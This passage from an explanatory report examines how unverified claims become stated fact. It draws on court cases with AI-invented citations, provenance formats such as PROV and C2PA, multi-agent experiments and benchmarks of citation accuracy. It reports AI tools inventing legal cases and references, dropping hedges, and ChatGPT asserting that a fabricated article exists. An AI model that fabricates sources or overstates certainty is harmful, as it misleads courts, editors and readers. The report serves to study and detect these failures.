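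In a May 2025 order, Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, reconstructed the chain of events. The lawyers at K&L Gates did not know that the outline came from AI tools and had not asked. Nobody at either firm had checked the citations. About nine of the 27 legal citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

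The status of the outline was lost when it moved between the firms. The first lawyer knew how he had made it and might reasonably have expected the people writing the brief to check the law, while they might have assumed he had already checked it because he was an experienced colleague sending them legal research. One sentence in the covering email would have made it clear who was responsible for checking.

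The lawyers also missed a second chance to catch the errors. When Wilner couldn't find two of the cases, he asked them about it. K&L Gates sent a new version that removed those two citations but kept other errors from the outline. They disclosed the use of AI only when he demanded sworn explanations. An editor who finds one invented reference in a draft should probably take it as a sign that the rest may contain errors too.

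Wilner struck the brief and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. He wrote that the citations had persuaded him, or at least interested him, and that he had almost used them in his own order. If he had, later lawyers could have cited that order as authority for the invented law.

### Two drafts that became court orders

That outcome came about in two other US federal courts the same summer, when judges issued documents that contained unreviewed text from AI tools.

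On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion allowing a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to continue. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that did not appear in them. A lawyer for the company pointed out the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, plaintiffs suing another drug company had already cited it to support their own case.

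On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education. His order named parties that weren't in the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements by people who had given none. The state's lawyers asked about it, and Wingate replaced the order within days.

Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Chuck Grassley released in October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, which violated the policies of his office and the law school. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order from documents in the case. Each judge said that the draft had gone onto the public record before his staff did their usual citation check.

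If the judges' own accounts are right, two facts about the text were lost. In New Jersey, the intern concealed where the research came from. In both courts, the text was a draft, and it lost that status and gained legal force when someone filed it. The wording didn't need to change, because clerks already write draft opinions in the judge's voice for the judge to sign.

The officials in charge of the bridge note would face a smaller version of this risk if only the file name marked it as a draft. Renaming the file would then turn every unchecked claim in it into the department's position, and comparing the text before and after would show no difference.

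### What the cases can show

| Claim or document | Type | Who noticed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| West Ham match | Status not passed on | Outsiders, after the report leaked |
| 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | Never marked | Dutch police, when asked |
| Fans "apparently" targeting communities | Marker lost | Dutch police disputed the claim |
| Bixonimania in a journal | Marker lost | The hoax's creator knew from the start |
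| Hancock's declaration | Placeholder filled with invention | Opposing lawyers |
| Alaska's phone policy | Status not passed on, or never marked | Journalists |
| *Lacey* brief | Status not passed on | The court's special master |
| New Jersey opinion | Status not passed on | A party's lawyer |
| Mississippi order | Status not passed on | The state's lawyers |

In every case except the hoax, the people who noticed the problem were outside the group that wrote the document. Most had a reason to look: opposing lawyers wanted to win, journalists wanted a story, and Wilner wanted to read the cases before ruling. The colleagues who received the text first had more opportunity to check it but less reason to, because they trusted whoever had sent it.

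The pattern partly reflects how such cases become public. When a colleague finds an invented reference before the document goes out, there is usually no court order or inspectorate's letter about it, so these cases would look the same even if internal checks worked most of the time. They can show how unchecked claims become stated fact, but not how often. They also can't show that models cause more of these failures than people do, since most of them drew attention because a model was involved.

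Courts are also overrepresented because lawyers give exact references, opponents have an incentive to look them up, and judges can demand sworn explanations. None of this applies to an office memo, so nobody is likely to question the author of the Tarrow Bridge note under oath if it gives the wrong cause for the closure.

False claims are overrepresented among these cases for a similar reason. If a model drops "may" from a sentence that happens to be true, no one complains, although the reader had no more reason to believe it than a false one.

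The small number of deleted markers in the table is especially weak evidence that deletion is rare. A reader can catch an invented reference by trying to look it up, but nothing in a sentence shows that someone deleted "[unverified]" from it. We know about the loss of "apparently" only because both police texts became public, and anyone investigating a similar loss in an office would need the earlier draft.

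## Can a claim's status be recorded outside the sentence?

A separate record can preserve a claim's verification status as long as programs pass the record along unchanged. Keeping the record linked to the right sentence is harder once someone rewrites the text or copies part of it into another file. Existing formats mostly describe where a document came from, and few have a built-in field for whether anyone checked a particular claim.

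### A record for one claim

Instead of relying on words such as "may", a writer or program can store the claim, its verification status, its source, the evidence and its history as separate fields that travel with the text. For the second claim in the bridge note, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | TB-2 |
| Claim | Corrosion in a main cable caused the closure of the Tarrow Bridge |
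| Verification status | Not checked |
| Source | Model draft, no source found |
| Evidence | None |
| History | Drafted by the assistant, 12 November |
| Location | Briefing note, second sentence |

The claim field leaves out "may" on purpose. The status field records the doubt instead, where a model that tightens the prose can't weaken it. But anyone who copies only the claim field gets a statement with no sign of doubt.

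If a model editing a draft changes "may have caused" to "probably caused", the claim's status record still reads "not checked", so a reader who opens the record can see that nobody has learned anything new about the cause. But the record has to point to the right sentence. If it stores the sentence's exact words, a search for them will find nothing after the edit. If it stores a position, such as "second sentence", adding a new opening sentence will shift the record onto the wrong claim, which is worse because the reader gets no sign of a problem. A hidden identifier in the file avoids both failures as long as every program that edits the file preserves it.

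The model merges the date and the cause into "Cable corrosion closed the Tarrow Bridge on 9 November." This sentence needs two records: TB-1 (confirmed by the county engineer) for the date and TB-2 (not checked) for the cause. Software that allows only one record per sentence has to drop one. Keeping only TB-1 makes the cause appear to have the engineer's support, while keeping only TB-2 loses the engineer's confirmation of the date.

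In a summary, another model writes, "Corrosion shut the bridge, which raises questions about the county's inspections." The first half rewords the claim recorded as TB-2, and the second half is new and has no record. A person or model has to decide whether "corrosion shut the bridge" is still the same claim, and can get that wrong. This is the weakest point of recording a claim's status outside the sentence, because the record and the sentence may both be intact with no reliable link between them.

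Several 2026 designs avoid part of the problem by tracking identifiers. In *Conflicted Records* (2026), each claim gets a code, such as C001, stored with the words it concerns. A program can follow these codes to trace an instruction to its source without interpreting any language. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) gives each claim a verification state and uses ordinary code, not the model, to determine which claims an assistant may state as fact. However, the model still words the answer and could slightly change the meaning of an approved claim.

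Splitting text into claims also still needs work. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), which links each claim in an answer to evidence, lists next steps that include calibrated human review and clearer measures of how well it extracts claims.

### When the record itself is wrong

A status such as "confirmed" can also mislead. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, notes that people read "accepted" as "true" when the record doesn't show who accepted something, under which rule and within what limits. In the bridge note, the status should include what the engineer confirmed, which was the date, since a later reader might otherwise assume she had checked the whole paragraph.

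Software can catch only some of these faults. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, giving each version one defect, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every version with a missing required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, rule, scope and limits were all present but empty. A check of this kind cannot detect false entries. A reader has to judge whether the entries are specific enough to use, and has to look outside the record to find out whether they are true, for example by calling the engineer again.

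People do leave such fields nearly useless. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content, and Brandes examined 25 of these statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. A language model classified the statements and Brandes checked the results, so the count is approximate. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the content of records or falsifying them. An office that requires a status for every claim can expect some people to type "checked" just to get the document out.

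### Passing records between models

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether structured records keep unsupported claims stable as models pass them along. They used only claims labeled "not enough info" in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The available evidence neither supports nor contradicts these claims.

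Each claim went through five stages. At each stage, a model received the previous model's output and had to "generate a concise verified summary for the next agent". No model checked anything, despite the word "verified", and the researchers added no evidence along the way. In the plain-text chains, the models received and returned only text. In the record chains, they also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the claim and these fields in JSON, a structured data format.

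The researchers used five small open models: Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They ran chains with the same model at every stage, then chains with all five in a fixed order, and repeated each claim three times with different random seeds.

To classify the changes, the researchers used a program that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. An output counted as equivalent if it and the original claim implied each other. If only the output implied the claim, the model had added something, and if only the claim implied the output, the model had left something out. The researchers set the program's thresholds using 145 outputs whose labels a person had reviewed.

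| After five stages | Same model, plain text | Same model, records | Mixed models, plain text | Mixed models, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Reduced | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Average share of unsupported added details | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

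In the same-model chains with plain text, most of the change came in the first stage, after which 74.73% of the outputs were still equivalent. That share fell by another 12 percentage points over the next four stages. In the mixed chains, the largest drop came at the fourth stage. After Qwen, Gemma and Llama, 79.27% of the plain-text outputs were still equivalent, but this fell to 41.60% after Mistral and 31.33% after Granite. Mistral always came fourth, so its own effect can't be separated from the effect of its position.

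Cao and Dou also counted how often a model returned complete provenance. An output had to pass five checks: valid JSON containing a claim, the same support status, the same source, the same evidence, and a correct history and stage count. In the same-model chains, 84–94% of outputs passed, depending on the stage. In the mixed chains, the rates were 100% for Qwen and Gemma, 99.67% for Llama, 64.60% for Mistral and 99.93% for Granite.

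The researchers compared each model's output with the record it received at that stage, so Granite could pass after Mistral had failed. Granite's 99.93% therefore doesn't mean that nearly every record reached the end of the chain intact. The researchers didn't report what share of chains kept a complete record throughout, but the failure rates at each stage limit the possible range. In the same-model chains, those rates add up to 48.23% over the five stages, so the share was between about 52%, if no chain failed more than once, and about 84%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. In the mixed chains, Mistral accounted for nearly all the failures, so the share must be about 64%.

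Some of those failures may be harmless, because an output with the wrong stage count fails even if its support status is correct. The published rates combine all five checks, so it's unclear how often a model changed the status itself, which is the failure that matters most for an unchecked claim.

### Provenance, or just a copied sentence?

The gain in stability may have little to do with provenance. A model that receives a one-sentence claim in a field and has to return a claim field can copy the sentence. A model asked for a plain-text summary is more likely to reword the claim, even when there is nothing to shorten.

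The mixed chains give some support to this explanation. With records, every output from the first three models was equivalent to the original. Cao and Dou also measured drift in meaning, on a scale where 0 is no change, and the average for those three stages was 0.000. Models rewording the claims would probably have produced at least a little drift.

A third kind of chain, with a JSON claim field but no status, source, evidence or history, could show whether the format or the other fields kept the claims unchanged. If about 97% of claims still came through unchanged, the format would explain the result. Cao and Dou leave tests of the separate components to future work. Copying may be good enough for an office, since a claim can't become more certain if nobody rewords it. But somebody eventually has to turn the fields back into prose, and the experiment ended before that step.

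The plain-text chains also contained no uncertainty marker or other sign that the claim lacked support, so the study doesn't show whether a record works better than "[unverified]" in the sentence. No person or model used the final output to make a decision. Kwon's models sometimes acted on notes that clearly expressed doubt, so a preserved status field may not change what a reader does. Stability also doesn't show that a claim is true, since a chain that copies a false claim perfectly scores as well as one that copies a true claim.

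Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, came closer to testing whether the content of a field matters, although they studied privacy. They wrote 36 scenarios in which one model passes information to another, with markers such as "for the coordinator only", "probably" and "not confirmed". When they limited the handoff to 25 words, the average survival score for markers fell from 0.88–0.95 to 0.56–0.69 across three models (1 means every marker survived word for word), while the score for facts stayed at 0.97 or higher. This is a good reason to give markers their own field, where they don't share a word limit with facts.

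In a later test, the receiving model got each fact with a field listing who was allowed to see it. Neither of the two main models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, revealed protected information in any of its 48 outputs. When the researchers reversed the entries in the field, the models revealed it in 44 and 38 outputs, respectively. The models evidently acted on the entries, so adding the field did not by itself protect the information. A wrong "confirmed" in the bridge record could do similar harm. The researchers annotated the correct entries themselves, and producing them automatically remains an open problem.

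### What existing formats can record

*PROV-DM*, published by the web standards body W3C, is a general model for describing where things come from. It uses entities (such as a document), activities (such as an edit) and agents (people, organizations or programs responsible for them). It can describe a single claim if someone treats the claim as an entity. TB-1 would then be an entity, the phone call an activity and the engineer an agent. The director's summary would be another entity, derived from TB-1 and TB-2.

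PROV has no ready-made field for "not checked", so an office would have to define one. The documentation for prov, a Python library for the model, explains that PROV records somebody's account of what happened, and that two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. If the official records that the engineer confirmed the cause and the engineer records that she confirmed only the date, the format will accept both. W3C does allow a set of provenance statements to have its own provenance, so a reader could at least see who made each record.

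**Nanopublications** are closer to the record for TB-2, because each one covers a single small statement. *The anatomy of a nanopublication* presents them as a way to find and credit individual scientific statements that papers repeat in many places. According to the documentation for nanopub, another Python library, each has three parts: the assertion, its provenance (how the assertion came about) and publication information, such as who created it and when. The provenance part can list several sources, as nanopub's *Setting publication info and provenance* shows, and the merged sentence about the date and the cause needs more than one.

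Nanopublications would also help readers trace the £40 million figure. If the briefing note and the budget paper each had a nanopublication for it, both could list the same forum post as the origin, and a reader who followed the links would see that the figure had one source instead of two.

*A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* describes how a nanopublication's web address can include a hash, a short code calculated from its content. Changing the content changes the code, so software can detect tampering, though not whether the original statement was correct. Because the old record can't be updated, the result of a later check has to go in a new nanopublication, which someone with the old address might never see.

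**Content Credentials.** The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records of how a file was made and edited. The standard uses "claim" to mean the signed data structure, not a statement in the text. The record, called a manifest, can refer to part of a document. One example in the specification attaches the description "AI assistant edited content" to a range of text in a Word file, and another points to characters 10 to 20 of a paragraph in a PDF.

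An organization could add its own kind of entry for "not checked", but other software might not recognize it. The standard includes ratings from 1 to 5, but they apply to entries in the manifest, such as whether a list of edits is complete, and not to sentences in the document. C2PA's principles exclude value judgments about provenance data. A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that the file still matches it, so an official could sign the false claim about cable corrosion and the signature would still be valid.

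C2PA also recommends creating manifests as seldom as practical, for example when someone creates or exports a file, because signing takes work. If a model drops "may" and someone deletes a tag between two exports, the manifest may record only that editing took place.

**Comments and tracked changes.** A word processor's comment can record a claim's status in ordinary language, anchored to the exact words: "County engineer confirmed the date by phone, 12 November. Cause not discussed." Tracked changes can show who deleted "[unverified]" and when. Neither needs new software or a standard vocabulary, which probably makes them the most practical option for a small office. But both are meant to be temporary. Microsoft advises people to accept or reject tracked changes and delete comments before sharing a document, so the people who need the record tend to receive the text without it.

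### What survives copying and conversion

| Record | One sentence copied elsewhere | Exported to PDF | Converted to plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV or nanopublication, stored separately | Lost unless a visible link goes with the sentence | Same | Same |
| C2PA manifest in a Word or PDF file | Lost | Needs a new manifest from software that supports C2PA | Lost unless the software adds a new one |
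| C2PA manifest in plain text | Usually lost or no longer valid | Uncertain | Kept only if the invisible characters survive |
| Comments and tracked changes | Sometimes kept between word-processor files | Depends on the settings | Comments lost, deleted text normally gone |

Converting a file doesn't damage a record stored elsewhere, but the text still needs something that leads back to it. Dublin Core, a metadata standards organization, lists a separate W3C note on ways to access provenance records. A visible link or a code such as "[TB-2]" can survive copying, PDF export and conversion to plain text because it consists of ordinary characters, but it is as vulnerable to rewriting as "[unverified]". Moving the status out of the sentence still leaves a small marker to protect, although losing that marker does less damage if the record can still be found.

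Whether Word's PDF export keeps comments and tracked changes depends on the current view, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. On a Mac, they can go missing even when they are visible on screen. A reply in the support thread *Mac MS Word Saving to PDF* explains that the markup area isn't part of the document's content, so the user has to choose "Document showing markup" when printing to PDF. An official who relies on a comment to record the engineer's call should open the PDF and check that the comment is there.

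The C2PA standard did not support embedding manifests in plain text until version 2.3, dated January 2026. The software converts the manifest into invisible Unicode characters and appends them to the end of the text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* states that these characters persist through copying and pasting. Encypher sells services based on the method. Its claim makes most sense when someone copies the complete text. Someone who copies a sentence from the middle won't copy the manifest, and someone who copies only the last sentence may copy the manifest too, but it will no longer match the shorter text.

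Pasting two signed notes together, invisible characters included, also causes a problem, because Encypher's validator reports an error when it finds more than one manifest in a text. There is no particular reason to expect a model that rewrites a signed note to reproduce the invisible characters either.

It is also uncertain whether ordinary software will preserve these invisible characters. A bug report for EncypherAI describes some that appeared to become corrupted when a user copied text out of LibreOffice Writer. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that the C2PA method uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules. They accept that it is unlikely to interfere with searching, as some earlier attempts to hide metadata in text did. The Unicode Consortium has since planned to formally define misplaced characters of this type in version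 18.0 of its standard. If programs begin to remove them, manifests could disappear during routine cleaning.

According to C2PA's guidance, platforms routinely remove or corrupt metadata. The guidance describes storing a copy of the manifest in a searchable repository, so that someone who finds a file without its manifest can retrieve the copy using a watermark in the content or a fingerprint calculated from it. This suits photographs, which remain recognizable after resizing. A sentence such as "Repairs will cost £40 million" has far fewer identifying features, and many documents might contain it.

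### Watermarks and "AI-generated" labels

A text watermark is a hidden signal that a particular model or service produced a passage. In one common method, the model chooses certain words slightly more often, and a program that has the pattern can later detect it in a long enough text. An "AI-generated" label gives similar information openly, and C2PA's standard includes a value that records that a trained algorithm created the content.

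All of these show who or what wrote a passage, but a reader of the bridge note needs to know whether anyone checked it. The model wrote both the sentence about the date and the one about the cause, so a perfect watermark would flag them equally, even though the engineer had confirmed the date. If the official then rewrote the sentence about the cause in her own words, the watermark might disappear while the claim remained unchecked. A claim written by a person can also be unchecked, as with the forum post about the £40 million.

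A label can still prompt someone to check a claim. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, labeling the outline as AI-generated might have led the lawyers at K&L Gates to look up its citations before they filed the brief. But the label wouldn't have shown which citations were wrong, and it would still have been accurate after someone had checked and corrected them all.

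## Do citation tools show which claims are supported?

Unlike an "AI-generated" label, a citation gives the reader a source to check, but it doesn't reliably show that the source supports the claim. Good tools now make it hard for a model to invent a source. But in one strict 2026 test, the best model's citations supported their claims only 77% of the time, and several widely used models scored below 50%.

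### How a citation gets into the text

A model without access to sources can easily combine real authors and a real journal with a made-up title. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models. Citation tools try to prevent this by tying the model's citations to real documents, either before or after it writes.

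Many search assistants retrieve sources before writing. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a careful version that some academic search tools use:

1. A database gives every passage its own identifier.
2. The model writes an answer from the passages it receives, citing only their identifiers.
3. An ordinary program checks that each identifier belongs to a retrieved passage.
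4. The program replaces the identifiers with full references.

The model never writes an author's name or a title, so it has almost no chance to invent one. But it can still misrepresent a passage. The method also depends on a collection of known documents. On the open web, an assistant may find a page that cites a nonexistent paper.

A citation interface goes further by returning the supporting words. Anthropic's developer guide *Citations* describes a system that splits documents into sentences and returns an answer in blocks, with the cited sentences and their locations attached. According to Anthropic, the feature won't cite documents or locations that the user didn't supply. But it doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim, and a request for only structured data may produce few or none.

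A quoted sentence beside the claim should help readers notice a lost hedge. If the source reads "corrosion may have caused the closure" and the answer reads "corrosion caused the closure", the reader can see that "may" is missing without opening the source. A warning elsewhere in the document is easier to miss. Developers can also attach a title and a note about the document, but the model can't cite either one. If an office put "AI-generated draft, not checked" in that note, the warning would not appear in any quotation.

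The remaining method is to match sources to claims after the text is written. This is risky because the person or program doing the matching is looking for a page that agrees with the sentence, as Alaska's education department seems to have done when it replaced its invented references. Matching is also difficult. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test in which models had to identify the paper a passage should cite. Models working alone were right 4–18% of the time, and a system that could search was right 68% of the time.

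| Method | Invented source | Real source that doesn't support the claim | Support for half the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from memory | Common | Possible | Possible |
| Retrieval with identifiers | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Citation interface | Very unlikely | Possible, but the quotation may reveal it | Possible, but the quotation may reveal it |
| Matched afterward | Unlikely if the program searches a real collection | Possible, especially if it matches by topic | Possible |

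The last column covers sentences such as "Cable corrosion closed the Tarrow Bridge on 9 November", followed by a link to a county notice that gives the date but not the cause. The link is real and relevant, so a reader who checks only the date will think the whole sentence is supported.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives rules for measuring both, but it counts whole sentences instead of separate claims.

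Suppose the official asks an assistant for a new paragraph on the bridge, and the assistant writes four claims with five citations, labeled A to E here.

| Claim | Cited sources | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed to all traffic on 9 November. | A: a county notice of a full closure, without a date. B: a news story that gives the date but mentions only cars. | Yes, by A and B together | 2 of 2 |
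| Corrosion in a main cable caused the closure. | C: a news story saying that corrosion may be the cause. | No | 0 of 1 |
| Repairs will cost £40 million. | D: the forum post. E: the budget paper. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The bridge will reopen in March. | None | No | None to count |

Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. A and B each support only part of their claim, but they count because together they support all of it.

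If the assistant had written that corrosion "may have caused" the closure, source C would have supported the claim, raising recall to 75% and precision to 100%. Certainty inflation can therefore be recorded as a missing source, but only if whoever judges the citation treats "may" as part of the claim.

The claim about the cost passes with two citations, although the real figure is £14 million and the budget paper copied the forum post. Both measures test whether the sources agree with the text, not whether the sources are right.

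Recall also depends on which statements need a source. Liu, Zhang and Liang expected a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) does not require a source for common knowledge or for sentences that only introduce what follows. This difference alone may make recall scores from different studies impossible to compare.

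### How often citations support their claims

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had 34 people judge answers from four search assistants. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. All four assistants are long out of date.

More recent tests cover research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) gave these agents 100 PhD-level research tasks and checked whether each cited page supported the claim. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The same paper describes DRACO, a 2026 test based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on that test.

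Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models in 2026. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links. A program then separated the reports into claims and citations and fetched the pages. It tested whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

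| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

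A reader who checks whether a few links work, or skims the pages for the right topic, will learn almost nothing about the results in the last column. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly identical scores on the two easier tests, but their scores on the hard test in that column differ by 29 points.

Fewer citations passed the last test when models were allowed more tool calls, such as searches. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 78.6% with a limit of two calls to 45.9% with 10 and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The researchers think the models confuse facts when they have too many sources to combine. Models may also make more detailed claims after a longer search, which are harder to support, and the test can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a thoroughly researched report may need more checking than a quick answer.

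There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. The study describes 130 queries, but every model's success rate in the main results is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that those results come from fewer queries. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the link applied only to the last sentence, the model would lose points for the others.

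These choices may help explain why newer models scored so much lower here than older ones did on *DeepResearch Bench*, especially since some of the queries came from that benchmark, so the difference isn't good evidence that citations have gotten worse. None of these results cover Anthropic's citation interface, and Anthropic gives no figures for its claim that the interface has better recall and precision than prompting.

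Editors most need recall, which shows how much of the text has support. The accuracy figures from *DeepResearch Bench* and from Onweller and colleagues are closer to precision. A report could score 100% on such a measure by citing one claim correctly and leaving the rest without sources.

### Can a program check the citations?

A claim checker tests whether a cited source supports a claim. Onweller and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3.5 trained for this task scored only 80% on the AttributionBench benchmark, by a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Newer models probably do better. Onweller and colleagues also mention research in which ambiguous human labels substantially changed how checkers ranked. If people disagree about whether "linked to" supports "caused", a checker's score partly depends on whose answer counts as correct.

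Suppose a checker correctly classifies 80% of good citations and 80% of bad ones. In a report with 100 citations, 40 of them bad, it will flag 32 bad ones and 12 good ones and miss eight bad ones, which still gives an editor a useful list to work through. If only five are bad, it will flag four of them along with 19 good ones.

The same problem affects studies that use a model as the judge. If the judge were wrong a fifth of the time, a model with perfect citations would score 80%, only three points above Claude Opus 4.5's 77%. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it was wrong.

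A reference checker has the easier task of finding out whether a cited work exists and whether its details are right. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five of these tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of those references, 33 were invented or had serious errors such as a wrong title or identifier.

| Checker | Bad references missed (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
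|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 (3%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 2 (6%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 4 (12%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 9 (27%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 (45%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags were no help on this set. This may be because it was built for one publisher's page layout. About half of the flags from three of the other four tools were correct, and the fourth, Hallucinator, did only slightly better. The test used just three documents, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one of them.

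False alarms matter more when bad references are rare. If 27 of 10,000 references were invented and RefChecker performed as it did here, it would flag about 26 of them and about 5,000 good ones. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, ran their own, much more selective program on 2.2 million citations. It flagged only 2,530, of which 739 turned out to be invalid. Checking the flags by hand still took 16 people about a month, and nobody knows how many invalid citations the program missed.

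A checker can also fail without any sign that it has. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) repeated an audit of 50 survey papers about AI. In the first audit, the software had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. Three of those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references that the second audit found. An editor should check that the program found the reference list before trusting a clean result.

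### Fabricated references in published papers

Scientific papers are the best place to count invented sources because large databases list most of what exists. Several teams published counts in 2026.

In *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Badalova and Mayr, Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

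Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, and in three collections of preprints. They measured the share of titles they couldn't find anywhere and subtracted the usual share from before ChatGPT. This estimates how many references were invented, but not which ones. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on the preprint server for physics and computer science, and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science and law. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

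Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers from the same archive. Different counting rules probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a standard identifier, so they missed any invented reference without one. They counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to a different work and its title could not be found. They also tested how many of the references they flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they had missed, as noted in Practical Neurology. Their count is best read as a minimum. The figure from Zhao and colleagues is a better guide to the total, but it may include real papers whose titles a model had garbled.

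*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) gives a third estimate, which is on the higher side. *Nature*'s news team and a company that sells a reference checker screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one source that apparently doesn't exist, 22 were false alarms, and 13 remained unclear. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 held for all of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

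In computer science, Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 1.61% of 2025 papers at eight conferences and similar venues, up from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe counted nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent one. In computing education, a smaller field, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three confirmed invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

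These counts don't prove that a model invented any particular reference. The timing suggests that models were involved, since the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues found more missing titles in papers whose wording showed signs of AI use. But paper mills, which sell fake research, also invent sources, and people misremember them.

### An invented paper with 43 citations

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, who edits an education journal, received a manuscript that cited him as the author of a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", that he had never written. Pam (2026) reproduces his account in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*. When Williamson searched for the title, he found it listed elsewhere with a different journal, the year 2022 and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. He and Piattoeva had written together, but they had not written that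 article.

By the time Tay looked into it, the version with Piattoeva had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar finds a reference in a paper's bibliography but can't locate the work, it may create a record labeled "[CITATION]". This is reasonable for an old book that exists only in print, but it makes an invented article look real, and later papers that cite the article add to its total.

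Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so Tay thinks people may have made the original mistake. But these were poor-quality sources, and their dates may be wrong. Later authors could have copied the reference from one another. Models may also have invented it independently, which would explain the differing journals and years. A study summarized in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* found that the reference combines real authors, journals, dates and keywords in a predictable way, so different models could easily produce similar references.

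Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article. It replied that the article existed and pointed to a web page, but the page belonged to another journal that had cited the same invented work. A paid version recognized the fake only some of the time.

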